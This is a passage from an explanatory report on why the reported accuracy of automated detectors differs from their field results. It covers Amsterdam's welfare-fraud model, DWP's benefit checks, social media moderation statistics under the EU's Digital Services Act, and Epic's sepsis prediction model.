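| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These figures imply that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were labeled worth investigating. When that share differs between groups, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot give both groups equal scores on all four measures.

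The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

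To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

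The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that warranted it. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

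Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to give ordinary applicants high scores. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias reversed.

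Part of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1 time in 13. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference would be much less likely to arise by chance.

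The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it appears. Pulitzer Center describes a pilot in which a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the model's 2023 results were compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when applicants may have been different.

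Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for Smart Check, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year to test and improve it. Smart Check had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias too but had not corrected it.

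### Scores against random checks

Agencies argue that a score can be useful without being right most of the time. If reviewers can check only some claims, a score that finds more errors than random selection saves money and spares honest people from pointless reviews. It is harder to establish whether real systems do this, as the UK's largest review program shows.

In DWP's Targeted Case Review, staff and contractors check existing Universal Credit claims, choosing most of them by rules based on data analysis. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24 percent. In the random sample for DWP's annual statistics, 24 percent of claims were incorrect, so at face value targeting found incorrect claims at a lower rate than random selection.

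DWP replies that the two figures are not comparable, because the program looks for larger errors while the random sample counts anything from 10 pence up. The objection is reasonable, but it also means the comparison cannot show that targeting works. Elsewhere, DWP claims that targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error. If that was true in 2024–25, reviewers applying the program's standards to random claims would have found errors in only about 8 percent. The program already reviews some randomly chosen claims, so DWP could show whether targeting works by publishing separate results for those and the targeted ones.

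The program's success rate fell as it grew.

| Year | Claims reviewed | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (from August) | 25,000 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,000 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 924,000 | 20% |

A decline like this is likely whenever reviewers start with the most suspicious claims and work down. The share of spending that was overpaid also fell across Universal Credit as a whole, from 12.4 percent in 2023–24 to 9.7 percent in 2024–25.

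Even at these rates, the program appears to pay for itself. It cost about £358 million over the three years, or £311 per review, and saved an estimated £581 million, or £505 per review. The savings include DWP's estimate of future overpayments that the reviews prevented, so they are less certain than the costs. Neither figure includes the time claimants spend gathering documents and attending interviews.

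DWP's strongest evidence for a learned score comes from the model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances, which did around three times better than random selection in 2024–25. DWP has not published the underlying rates, but its upper estimate of fraud and error is 7.5 percent of the money advanced. If the same share of requests was fraudulent, the model's precision would be about 22 percent, which is a rough upper limit.

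*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a DWP letter saying that staff rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. The table shows how many legitimate requests reviewers would have had to check to find 7,000 fraudulent ones, assuming the model was three times better than chance throughout and every rejection was correct.

| Share of requests that are fraudulent | Precision of the model | Legitimate requests checked, using the model | Legitimate requests checked, at random |
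|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 22.5% | 24,000 | 86,000 |
| 3% | 9% | 71,000 | 226,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 226,000 | 693,000 |

In every row, most of the people flagged are honest, yet the model spares tens or hundreds of thousands of others from a check. The burden on legitimate applicants is also fairly small. The median delay is one day, although they may have to find extra evidence. DWP previously required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance.

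The model has stopped only a small amount of fraud, however. The 7,000 rejections are about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. NAO puts the total savings at £4.4 million, or about £1.5 million a year. That is only about 2 percent of the total fraud and error by value if £60 million a year still got through, or 13 percent if £10 million did. DWP credits its other controls with preventing far more. It cannot separate the model's cost from its wider spending on data analysis.

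The model was also more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals for extra checks, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The two groups therefore fare equally on one of the measures used in Amsterdam, the share of flags that are wrong, but non-UK nationals fare worse on the measure Amsterdam chose, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. Applicants aged 45 and over fare worse than those aged 35 to 44 on both measures, because the model flagged them more often and a smaller share of those flags were right. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it to reduce these differences.

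## How much harmful content do platforms' automated systems catch?

Social media companies publish detailed figures about the posts they remove, but these reveal little about the harmful posts the companies miss. In 2021, Facebook employees estimated that its automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech views. That year the company advertised a figure of 97 percent for the same systems. Both can be right, because the 97 percent was a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech on the site.

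### Three figures about removed posts

Platforms most often advertise their proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses this definition for Facebook and Instagram. Some platforms also publish the precision of their removals, and many publish how often they reverse a removal after the author appeals.

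Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 are hateful. Its software removes 990 posts before anyone reports them, and 970 of these are hateful. Staff remove another 30 hateful posts after users report them. Authors appeal against 100 of the removals, and the platform restores 5 posts.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 990 / 1,020 | 97% |
| Precision of automated removals | 970 / 990 | 98% |
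| Appeals that succeed | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Recall | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |

The first three rows look excellent, yet 9,000 hateful posts are still up.

The proactive rate can rise when a platform catches less hate speech. If staff handled fewer complaints and removed only 10 reported posts, the rate would rise to 99 percent. If they worked through a backlog and removed 2,030 reported posts, recall would triple to 30 percent, but the proactive rate would fall to 33 percent.

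In 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, these changes inflated the apparent success of the company's AI in its public statistics.

### Facebook's internal estimates

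The Journal's evidence came from tens of thousands of pages of internal research that Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, secretly copied in 2021. In one document, from mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that generated 2 percent of the views of hate speech. The engineer thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

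The documents differ on what these percentages are shares of. The Journal describes them as shares of views, but CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 study as estimating that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate", and Gizmodo Australia quotes another document that puts deletions at under 5 percent of the hate speech "posted to Facebook". The share of posts could differ greatly from the share of views, since a few popular posts can account for most views. If the employees counted only actual views, they also left out posts that the software deleted before anyone saw them. Still, all the estimates for hate speech are 5 percent or less. CNN (2021) reports that the figures were low because there was too much content for human reviewers and because algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depends on context.

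Facebook's public statements were easy to misread. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress in 2020 that the company removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). That figure excludes any hate speech the company didn't find. A year later, Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI removed more than 97 percent of content deemed hateful or dangerous, which most readers would take to mean that about 3 percent stayed up.

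The company replied that removals are the wrong measure. Guy Rosen, then the executive in charge of its work against harmful content, argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the most important measure is prevalence, the share of viewed content that is hate speech. He put it at 0.05 percent, or 5 views in every 10,000. At that rate, someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days.

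Prevalence has an advantage over the proactive rate because it includes posts the platform missed. It also reflects steps short of removal. When its software's confidence was too low to delete a post, Facebook showed the post to fewer people, and the internal estimates of removals do not count this.

But prevalence can be low simply because hate speech is rare. If removals prevented 5 percent of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053 percent instead of 0.05 percent.

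Rosen also reported that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Changes in measurement alone can produce shifts of that size. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples.

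Meta's newer figures on fraud, like its older ones on hate speech, do not show how much harmful content it failed to remove. The company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. But Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10 percent of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta responded that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of its approach to fraud.

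In 2019, before any of this came out, a group of independent experts called on Facebook to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The company had commissioned the group to assess its transparency reports. The experts also wanted it to publish reversals on appeal, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. Davy, a former data scientist in this field, describes Facebook's response as non-committal. The company argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

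### Precision in recent reports

Meta published its first precision figures in December 2025, six years after the experts' report. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

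Meta measures precision by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. Relabeling is much better than counting successful appeals because it includes removals that nobody contested. However, the reviewers work for Meta and apply its reading of its own rules. The measurement covers most, but not all, of Meta's removals.

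Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. That figure resembles a false positive rate, and it is low mainly because nearly all posts are harmless and the software leaves them alone. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish regular data on how they moderate content. Since early 2026 they have had to use a common template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes. TikTok's latest DSA figures are for the second half of 2025, when it removed about 112 million items in the EU and its software handled 93.8 percent of violating content without human review. Social Media Today quotes the company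 as reporting that 97.6 percent of these automated decisions were "confirmed as correct".

If software made 93.8 percent of TikTok's 112 million removals, a precision of 97.6 percent means that about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many harmful posts TikTok left up.

How well TikTok's figure measures wrongful removals depends on how the company confirmed the decisions. Relabeling a random sample would give a fair estimate. Counting every removal as correct unless someone appealed successfully would have the same weakness as ShotSpotter's 97 percent figure.

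TikTok (2025) had reported a higher accuracy rate, 99.2 percent, for the first half of 2025, when it removed 27.8 million items. The later total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Short comments may be harder to judge than videos, so the drop in accuracy does not show that TikTok's software got worse.

Worldwide figures for videos suggest more mistakes. TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the reinstated videos were among those 175 million and each reinstatement corrected a mistake, precision was at most about 95 percent. TikTok's proactive rate that quarter was 99.1 percent.

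The DSA requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show that a poor filter can therefore score well. Their filter removed any comment containing one of ten words, and they tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. It was nearly 95 percent accurate, although it caught only 33 percent of the toxic comments and 42 percent of the comments it removed were harmless.

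Wei and colleagues argue that the law should mean precision and recall. Low precision means a platform is suppressing lawful speech, and low recall means it is leaving people exposed to abuse, so the two measures correspond to rights the Act has to balance. Davy makes the same argument and traces the omission of these measures to the law's drafting. In 2020 the European Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the list in its questionnaire closely resembles the one in the final law.

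Each company has chosen its own indicator of accuracy. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) found in *From Reports to Reality* that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, while TikTok reported 98.6 percent accuracy and a 1.4 percent error rate. These figures don't show which platform's software makes fewer mistakes.

### Appeals as evidence

The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews posts against the platform's own rules. The table shows its results from April 2025 to March 2026, calculated from counts in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The table includes only cases in which reviewers saw the post.

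| Platform | Reported hate speech left up: cases reviewed | Share overturned | Removed posts of all kinds: cases reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% | 83 | 49% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% | 167 | 47% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% | 341 | 55% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% | not given | not given |

Across the four platforms, the reviewers overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up reported hate speech, or 70 percent.

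The Centre's 83 percent figure for TikTok is compatible with TikTok's 97.6 percent precision, because the Centre's figure concerns posts that TikTok kept, while the precision figure concerns posts that its software removed. A person may also have decided to keep a reported post, so these cases test the whole moderation system, not just the software.

The figures for removed posts are harder to reconcile, because the Centre's figures and the platforms' precision both concern removals. The Centre overturned about half of the TikTok removals it reviewed, whereas TikTok reports that 2.4 percent of its automated removals are wrong. The likely reason is that people seldom pursue a dispute unless they believe the platform made a mistake. At a precision of 97.6 percent, half of the disputes would involve wrongful removals if users whose posts were wrongly removed were about 41 times as likely to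 go to the Centre as users whose posts were correctly removed. For Facebook, with a precision of 91 percent and 55 percent of disputed removals overturned, the ratio would be about 12. Neither ratio seems impossible for a procedure that few users know about and that takes 65 days on average.

The hate speech cases are an even less typical sample. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed over posts that platforms had kept up. These groups look for posts that break the rules and know how to argue a case. The Centre overturned 68 percent of the decisions they challenged, with rates from 64 percent for the Polish group to 84 percent for the Slovak one. A random sample of reported posts that platforms had kept up would probably contain far fewer violations, since users also report posts that merely annoy them.

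Platforms also influence the sample, because the Centre depends on them to send it the disputed content. When they do not, it usually rules for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. The Centre rightly reports these rulings separately, since including them would raise the overall share overturned from 59 to 88 percent. But platforms supplied the content in only about a third of disputes over removed posts. If they were more willing to send cases they expected to win, the true share of wrongful removals among those disputes is higher than the Centre's figure of 52 percent. This is less of a problem for posts that are still up, because reviewers can often see them by following a link.

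A biased sample can still show where a system fails. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram, many of them over comments comparing Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of these cases and found that the content in all 20 broke Meta's rules. Most of the Slovak group's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*) that many failures seem to come from weak review of context and limited language expertise. Users also evade filters by replacing letters in slurs with symbols or mixing alphabets. Hughes left it to regulators to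 decide whether the pattern amounts to a systemic breach of the Act.

In late 2024, Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Davy notes that the number of appeals stayed level but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was making more mistakes, though it cannot show how many, because not everyone appeals when their post is wrongly removed.

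### Estimating recall from a sample

A platform can estimate its recall by having people label a random sample of the posts that are still up. But harmful posts, like missed gunshots, are so rare that the sample has to be large.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which makes better use of the same number of labels. A classifier first scores every visible post for how likely it is to break the rules. The auditor sorts the posts into groups by score, and people label a random sample from each group. The estimate for the whole platform weights each group by its size:

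share of visible posts that are harmful = sum over all groups of (group's share of visible posts × share of the group's sample that is harmful)

In the example of the platform with a million posts, suppose the 100,000 with the highest scores include 8,000 of the 9,000 hateful posts that remain. Labeling 500 posts from the high-scoring group and 500 from the rest would give a margin of error about 40 percent smaller than labeling 1,000 posts at random. A poor classifier would reduce this improvement, but it would not bias the result, because people decide which posts are harmful and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

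The auditor also has to decide how many posts to label in each group. Wei and colleagues start with 50 from each of eight groups, then concentrate the remaining labels on the groups where harmful and harmless posts are most mixed. They tested this on the comments their ten-word filter had missed. Estimating the toxic share to within a fifth of its true value took about 940 labels, compared with 2,247 for a simple random sample. With either method, the estimate of the filter's recall would range from about 29 to 38 percent.

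An annotator in the study labeled about 600 comments an hour, so 940 labels would take less than two hours. Rarer content takes longer. At the 0.05 percent prevalence that Facebook reported for hate speech in 2021, a simple random sample would need about 192,000 labels for the same relative precision, or 320 hours at that speed. A company of Meta's size could afford that, and Meta already labels samples of viewed content to measure prevalence.

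Wei and colleagues also applied the method to comments from December 2022 in six Reddit communities. They estimated how many personal attacks were still visible and compared this with the number of comments moderators had removed. Because they could not see the removed comments, they assumed all of them were personal attacks, so the results are upper limits.

| Community | Visible comments that were personal attacks | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
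|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% |

The 84 percent for r/legaladvice is probably far too high, because moderators there remove many comments for being off topic. The low figures depend on a broad definition of a personal attack, which included sarcasm, condescension and accusing someone of ignorance. Moderators may have seen many of these comments and judged them acceptable. People and automated systems both removed comments, so the table does not measure Reddit's software alone.

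A law requiring platforms to report recall would therefore have to define what counts as harmful and specify which posts to include. Wei and colleagues suggest that a platform could report its recall either for all visible content or only for posts that users have flagged. The Appeals Centre's cases all involve flagged posts, which a platform has less excuse for missing because it was specifically warned about them.

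### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. According to KPMG, one of the firms that does these audits, 17 platforms and 2 search engines had to be audited in the first year. The auditors assess whether a company complies with the Act. Because the Act does not require anyone to measure recall, the share of harmful content that a platform catches, a platform can pass without it. Davy found that the first audit reports did not really engage with how to measure the effectiveness of moderation.

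Sekwenz and colleagues report that Ernst & Young's 2024 audit of Instagram focused on governance and internal controls and found Meta's moderation systems largely adequate. The firm also noted that Meta had no fully standardized way to reconcile its transparency reports with the DSA's public database, where platforms must record the reasons for each moderation decision.

Sekwenz and colleagues compared the two records and found that Instagram's third report counted 18.0 million terminated accounts, while the database listed 12.6 million for the same period. For the fourth report, the database figure was higher, at 23.7 million against 18.5 million. Different definitions may explain part of this, because the reports refer to terminated accounts and the database entries to restricted ones. An outsider therefore cannot use one record to verify the other, though the mismatch does not show that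 Instagram hid anything.

The study also found that the categories in Instagram's first report added up to 4.9 million removals, but the report gave a total of 76.3 million. The total included "other violations" that the report did not break down. Many of these were probably spam, which had its own category in the second report and made up 80 percent of the removals in that report.

Spam also raises the overall figures for automation above those for more difficult content. In the fourth report, software accounted for 99.8 percent of spam removals and 86 percent of all removals, but only 28 percent of removals for fraud and deception.

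Instagram's hate speech removals fell by half between the third and fourth reports, from 1.45 million to 0.72 million. Users may have posted less hate speech, Meta may have changed its rules, or its systems may have missed more. An estimate of recall for each period would help distinguish between these explanations.

The template introduced in 2026 uses the same categories as the database, which should make it easier to find discrepancies between a platform's reports and its database entries. But even if the two matched perfectly, they could still leave out every harmful post that the platform failed to remove.

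## Why do field results and reported accuracy differ?

The largest gaps between reported accuracy and field results arise mostly because the two figures measure different things. Examples are ShotSpotter (97 percent reported, 13 percent in the field) and Facebook (97 percent reported, 3 to 5 percent in the field). When testers measured the same thing in both settings, the field figure sometimes matched the reported one and was at worst about half of it.

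A detector's field and test figures may differ even if it works equally well in both settings, because the figures may not measure the same thing. One may be recall and the other precision. They may have different denominators, such as all the faces a camera scanned and only the faces that triggered an alert. They may come from settings with different base rates or from different thresholds, as with Corsight's benchmark results and its results from cameras on police vans. They may also be based on different definitions of a real target.

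A detector can also perform worse in the field than in the test. The inputs may be harder, the cameras or microphones may be poorer, or the people may be different. An update may change the software, reviewers may start to trust the detector too much, and people who want to avoid detection may learn how.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on equal numbers of targets and non-targets and measures a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. A city buys the detector, and an auditor later finds that only 14 percent of its alerts are correct. The table explains the difference in three steps.

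| | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 50% | 90% | 1% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Targets become rare | 1% | 90% | 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| Recall falls | 1% | 50% | 1% | 33.6% | 98.5% |
| False positives rise | 1% | 50% | 3% | 14.4% | 96.5% |

Precision fell by 84.5 points, and 51 of those points were lost before the detector itself got worse. Accuracy is higher in the last row than in the vendor's test, even though the detector misses half of its targets there and raises three times as many false alerts per non-target.

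The number of points for each step depends on the order of the steps. If recall and the false positive rate had worsened first, with half the cases still real targets, precision would have fallen only from 98.9 to 94.3 percent, and the change in base rate would have caused nearly all of the drop. Odds avoid this problem:

odds that an alert is right = (recall / false positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

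In the vendor's test, the odds that a flag is correct are 90 to 1. The lower base rate in the field divides those odds by 99. The detector's own decline divides them by another 5.4, because the loss of recall divides them by 1.8 and the extra false positives by 3. The order of the changes doesn't affect these factors.

### Three kinds of shift

Machine learning researchers use the term "dataset shift" when the data a system handles in use differ from the data it was tested on. They write X for the inputs, such as a sound recording or the facts about a claimant, and Y for the correct answer. The definitions in the table follow *Shift Happens* (2021) and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023).

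| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In inputs (covariate shift) | How common each kind of input is, P(X) | The chance that a given input is a target, P(Y given X) | More faces in dim light |
| In base rate (prior probability shift) | How common targets are, P(Y) | What targets and non-targets look like, P(X given Y) | Fewer gunshots among the loud bangs |
| In the relation between inputs and truth (concept shift) | The chance that a given input is a target, P(Y given X) | Often the inputs themselves, P(X) | An old pattern acquires a new meaning |

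A shift in base rate changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate, because recall is calculated only among targets and the false positive rate only among non-targets. If a detector outputs a probability, an engineer who knows the new base rate can correct it with Bayes' theorem. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets might give a case a 90 percent chance of being a target, which is odds of 9 to 1. If 1 case in 100 is a target in the field, the engineer divides those odds by 99 and gets a chance of about 8 percent.

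When inputs shift, what counts as a target stays the same, but a detector may do badly on inputs that were rare in its training data. These errors may barely affect the overall test score because the test contained few such inputs.

Concept shift is the hardest kind to handle. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy areas on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labeled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Software trained on the old labels would keep giving the old answer. No formula can correct this without new labeled cases, because the X-rays alone don't show that the correct label has changed.

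### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented comparison of a vendor's figures with outside tests involves a model that hospitals use to detect sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells the medical records software that more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100.

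Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC covers every threshold and does not depend directly on the base rate, so a difference in threshold or base rate cannot explain a gap between two AUROC figures.

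In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center. They used the scores the software produced between December 2018 and October 2019, with an alert threshold of 6. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63. The following table is based on the study's counts.

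| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33 percent, the false positive rate was 17 percent, and precision, the share of alerts that were right, was 12 percent. The university's summary describes the AUROC of 0.63 as sorting patients correctly 63 percent of the time, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for precision.

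Staff would have had to evaluate about 8 patients to find one with sepsis, if they evaluated each patient only once and counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. If they instead reevaluated patients at every high score and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

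Singh traced the gap in AUROC to two of Epic's definitions. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

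Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. The AUROC would have been the same at any threshold. The hospital used the same threshold for its own alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

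The company also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients, 7 percent of all sepsis cases, triggered an alert and did not receive antibiotics promptly. The benefit could be real, but staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients for each of those 183.

Epic also cited more favorable studies. One, from the University of Colorado's health system, found the model more accurate than the warning score already in use there (MedCity News, 2021), with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of 7 hours after the first lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

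### Scores that arrive after the doctor

The Colorado result suggests that the model may often have recognized sepsis after doctors did. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and changed only that time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
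|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests counted as signs of suspicion. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of the hospitalizations, so choosing patients at random would give a precision of about 5 percent.

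When late scores were counted, the software separated Michigan's patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC of 0.87, higher than any Epic had claimed. The comparison is not exact, because Kamran and colleagues did not use Epic's billing-based definition of sepsis, but it suggests that most of the gap came from timing and much less from anything unusual about Michigan's patients.

The original model included antibiotic orders among its inputs. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the model's data reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer reaches the model through its inputs. An earlier data cutoff also leaves the model with fewer test results, so leakage may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

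Real differences between hospitals also affect accuracy. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A review of outside tests found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model, according to TechTarget, so Michigan's result was not an outlier.

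COVID-19 then changed which patients were in the hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

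The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may have needed attention. A jump in alerts shows that the inputs have changed, but an auditor needs to know the patients' diagnoses to tell whether the model has become less accurate.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. When critics cited the Michigan results that year, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that the study did not reflect the updated model, a claim that later tests support.

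Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the updated model's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

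Most of the sepsis detector's alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of alerts were correct. That share depends heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients, as results from two of the four health systems show.

| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 4% |
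| Share of encounters with sepsis | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 26% | 20% |

The model separated patients better at MetroHealth, but its alerts were right less often there because sepsis was rarer.

The 60 percent recall figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers recall there to about 42 percent.

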